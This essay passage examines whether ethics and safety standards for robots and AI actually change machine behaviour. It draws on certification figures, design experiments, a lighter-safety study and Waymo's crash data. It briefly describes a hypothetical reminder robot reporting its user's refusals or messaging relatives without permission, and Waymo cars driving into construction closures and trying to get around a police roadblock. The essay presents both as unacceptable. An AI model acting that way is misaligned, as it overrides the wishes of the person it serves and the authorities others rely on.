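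The two views are partly compatible, because a designer can use explicit moral reasoning to make a product safe. But the second is more useful for a standard, because it lets an assessor require the maker to publish the constitution, number each version, and test the robot with and without the constitution after every update.

It also prevents a maker from using a written rule where a more reliable safeguard is available. The reminder robot's model might follow a written rule about messages to the daughter 99 times in 100, whereas an off switch in ordinary software doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

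## What evidence is there that standards improve how machines behave?

A standard could require the maker to put that off switch in ordinary software. The standard would help the woman only if the maker adopted it, the designers then made different decisions, the robot behaved differently as a result, and she came to less harm. Each step needs its own evidence because any of them can fail. A company can buy a standard and never apply it, and managers can ignore what a design workshop recommends. A robot may also behave differently without helping its user, for instance if it asks for her consent so often that she stops listening.

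| Step | Safety standards | Ethics standards |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt the standard | Routine, with published counts | A few well-known certificates, for software and city services |
| Designers decide differently | Few experiments, since the work is part of ordinary engineering | A handful of small experiments with mixed results |
| The product differs | Laboratories can measure forces and stopping distances | Redesigns on paper |
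| People come to less harm | Good studies of some household products, but no known study of a robot standard | No known study |

A good study of harm would make the other evidence almost unnecessary, because a standard that changed nothing can't benefit people. Evidence from the first step is the easiest to collect and the least informative.

### Who has adopted the standards?

Electrical safety standards are very widely used. Under the CB Scheme, an international scheme linked to the IEC, a maker can have a product tested once and use the certificate in many countries. Nemko's *The CB Scheme statistics for 2025 now available* (2026) puts the number of certificates issued in 2025 at 134,403, up 7.4% from the year before. Robots can get safety certificates too. In 2014, a Panasonic bed that turns into a wheelchair became the first product certified to ISO 13482.

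There is no similar count for BS 8611, since nobody can claim to comply with it. The nearest thing to an ethics certificate is CertifAIEd, a scheme that IEEE runs for autonomous and intelligent systems in general. The company and the assessors agree on what they will examine, then work out the ethical risks and choose the relevant criteria. The assessors check the company's evidence, and a successful product gets a mark. The four sets of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessment can use any subset of them, so a buyer who sees the mark has to ask which sets the assessors applied. None of the four covers emotional dependence, so a reminder robot that says "I missed you" might well earn the mark.

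IEEE lists about 300 CertifAIEd assessors by name, up from the 167 reported in Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*. The scheme's best-known certificates have not gone to robots. IEEE (2021) announced that Vienna was the first city to earn the mark, and still gave it as the notable example in 2026. The German testing company TÜV SÜD issued its first CertifAIEd certificate to a logistics start-up, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024).

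IEEE has since added a cheaper option. A qualified assessor pays up to $999 a year for a licence, and a company pays $499 a year to list an assessed product in a register. The company may then label the product "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for full certification, but few shoppers will know the difference between "assessed with" and "certified".

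A quality mark for robots has made little progress. Verdict reported that the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a non-profit think tank, and the consultancy Deloitte had announced a mark that would rate each product out of three and appear as a small sticker on the robot. The criteria included safety and the treatment of workers and the environment. The OECD's *FRR Quality Mark for (AI Based) Robotics* describes the project as still in its pilot phase. UL Solutions, an American testing company, has begun to certify the safety of products that contain AI, but Panel Builder US's *UL Solutions Issues First Certifications Under AI Safety Testing Service* reports that the first two certificates went to an energy management system and a smart-building platform.

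A large number of ethics certificates would be weak evidence that standards improve how machines behave. Certification is voluntary, so careful companies are more likely to apply, and their machines might have behaved better even without it.

### Do designers decide differently?

The best-known experiment on this question had a discouraging result. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The others learned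 only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then read 11 short cases, most of them drawn from real dilemmas that programmers had discussed online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the cases, for students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write the test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

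The experiment does not rule out that codes have an effect. With groups of about 50, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least roughly 27 percentage points on a choice that splits people evenly. In one case about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, against 50% of the others, but even that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code.

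Of the 63 students, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the test. None of those 19 had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases may influence developers more than principles do. That is plausible, but knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

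Later studies tested documents that are closer to a designer's task. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they worked with it. Eleven also received a datasheet, which describes where the data came from and what it contains. This group raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. Bednar and Spiekermann's study of students suggested a similar effect, though it had no control group.

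BS 8611 and IEEE 7000 are more like these later interventions than like the ACM code, because both give a team work to do on a particular product. This is some reason to expect them to be more effective than a code that people read once. But a team that notices a problem may still not fix it, especially when the fix costs money.

### From a different product to less harm

It is fairly easy to check whether a product meets a safety standard. A laboratory can push a robot arm against a sensor and see whether the force stays within 140 newtons. This shows that the arm meets the limit, but not that it would have exceeded the limit without the standard. Most of the evidence for ethics standards comes from exercises on paper. Winfield and Winkle removed a function from an imaginary robot bear, and Menon and colleagues listed hazards of a real robot but did not rebuild it.

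Researchers have measured the effect of some safety standards on harm. Since 1994, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has required disposable cigarette lighters to be difficult for children under five to operate. Linda Smith, Michael Greene and Harpreet Singh evaluated the rule in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant cigarette lighters* (2002). They compared fires started by under-fives playing with lighters with those started by older children, before and after the change. Fires started by under-fives fell by 58% relative to the older group.

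This study is convincing because it used older children as a comparison. Fires might have become rarer even without a standard, since fewer adults were smoking and more homes had smoke alarms. But those changes affected families with children of all ages, whereas the new lighters mainly stopped the youngest children from using them. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of a robot standard.

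### The record of driverless cars

Of all autonomous systems, driverless cars have the best data on harm. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
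|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over that distance, human drivers at the average rate would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 182. Waymo counts any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records in the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo counts vehicles instead of collisions, so a crash between two human drivers counts twice, which is fair because the human mileage includes both cars.

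Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If police records were complete, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%, which is still very large. The airbag figures don't need this adjustment. The objection that Waymo's cars often drive empty doesn't apply to them either, because airbags inflate whether or not anybody is inside.

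This comparison has limits. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller. The cities where Waymo was studied have little snow, and Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. It has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. The human drivers' cars are also older on average, but in an insurance study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. Waymo did the main analysis itself, although its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data.

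The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars had problems but have driven too little for a reliable result.

### Few injuries and unacceptable conduct

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them the following May because its cars had been driving into closed construction zones, and began resuming them on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). During the pause, it recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

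On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The ban took effect on 11 November. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before the ban ends.

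The low injury rate is compatible with the ban, because injury counts leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as a car driving among road workers and missing them all. The 13 earlier incidents are also too few to prove much. Even if none of them hurt anyone, the risk of injury in each could still have been about one in five.

The patrol cars raise a different issue, which the rate of injuries per mile doesn't measure. A human driver who tried to slip past a police roadblock would have done something wrong even if the road beyond were empty, because other people rely on drivers to obey such signals. Similarly, a reminder robot could halve the number of missed doses and still treat its user unacceptably by reporting her refusals.

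The evidence strongly suggests that the cars are less dangerous than people on city streets, where California still allows them, so it would be just as wrong to conclude from the ban that they are more dangerous. A sensible regulator needs both kinds of information, and the state restricted the cars only where they had behaved badly.

Neither the injury rate nor the ban isolates the effect of a standard. Waymo's cars differ from human-driven cars in their sensors, software, maintenance and obedience to speed limits, and staff can advise them remotely. The 82% figure reflects all these differences together. To attribute an improvement to a standard, researchers would have to compare driverless cars whose makers followed it with similar cars whose makers did not. The ban shows that Waymo's software and its earlier repair were inadequate, but not whether a standard was missing, too weak or badly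 applied.

The episode is better evidence about enforcement. The state could change what the cars did within days because Waymo needs its permit. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not cover.

### Why service robots have no such record

Regulators can judge driverless cars because American companies must report their crashes and the distance driven is known. The California State Assembly counted 927 reported crashes over 12 months, and more than nine million test miles driven in the state by permit holders in a year. Service robots have no equivalent figures for accidents or use.

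There are also too few of the robots that raise the hardest ethical questions. LiveNews.co.nz reports that almost 34.2 million consumer robots were sold in 2025, but most of these do household chores and rarely talk to people. The 7,000 full-size humanoids sold that year were meant for commercial and professional use. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes each year, and the International Federation of Robotics strongly discourages comparing its yearly reports. Researchers therefore cannot add up the sales to find out how many robots are in use.

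There is no shared register of incidents involving robots. Agarwal and Nene observe that most countries have no legal mandate, common categories, set procedures or certification for reporting AI incidents. A hospital may record that a woman broke her hip at home without recording that she tripped over a robot. Ethical harms, such as nagging by a machine, are even less likely to be recorded because people do not go to hospital for them.

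Incident counts would also be hard to interpret without figures on exposure. Suppose hospitals reported 40 falls involving home robots one year and 60 the next. If the number of robots in homes had doubled, reported falls per robot would have dropped by a quarter. That rate could still mislead if many of the new robots were unused, so makers would have to report hours of use as well. The robots could record those hours without sending any data about what happened in the home.

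### A study that could measure the effect of an ethics standard

A laboratory experiment on hypothetical cases cannot establish whether BS 8611 or IEEE 7000 improves a robot. A stronger study would have teams build the same product with and without the standard, and then observe people who live with the results. For a reminder robot, it could run as follows:

1. Researchers ask older people, relatives and care workers what a good or bad robot would do, and fix the measurements before any design begins. These include messages sent without permission, reminders after a refusal, and missed doses.
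2. Forty teams receive the same hardware, the same brief and the same budget. By lot, 20 of them follow the ethics standard. The other 20 spend the same number of hours looking for possible problems in any way they like.
3. Testers who do not know which team built which robot put each one through the same refusals, visits and goodbyes.
4. Each design that passes a basic safety check goes to ten randomly chosen households for six months.
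5. The researchers compare the two groups of teams, including how useful people found the robots.

The second group needs the same number of hours because extra attention alone might improve a design. The measurements should be based on what users say matters rather than on the standard, since teams that had read the standard would otherwise know in advance what would be measured. Missed doses should also be counted, because a change that makes a robot more respectful could also stop it from doing its job.

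The number of teams matters more than the number of households. If one team used the standard and another did not, a trial in a thousand homes could show which robot was better, but not whether the standard or a better programmer was the reason. Suppose that 60% of ordinary teams build a robot that messages relatives without permission, and that the standard cuts that share to 20%. A study with about 20 teams in each group would detect the difference four times out of five. If the standard cut the share only to 45%, the study would need about 170 teams in each group.

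An effect on injuries would be even harder to detect. If one household in 100 had a robot-related injury each year and the standard halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 households in each group for a year. A first study should therefore measure behaviour and common complaints, leaving rare injuries to be tracked in a register.

If each team has four people and works for six weeks, the design stage alone would take 960 person-weeks, or about 20 years of one person's time. That is expensive for a university, but it would cost far less than imposing a useless standard on an industry.

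China may offer a cheaper way to test whether a standard works. Its planned ethics standard would be compulsory for humanoids but apparently not for companion robots shaped like animals or boxes, which could serve as the comparison group, as older children did in the lighter study. If complaints about emotional pressure fell among owners of humanoids but not among owners of the other robots, the standard would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the two kinds of robot attract different buyers, and makers may change their designs before the rule takes effect. Someone would also have to start recording complaints and hours of use before the standard is ready, possibly in 2028, because nobody could collect those figures later.
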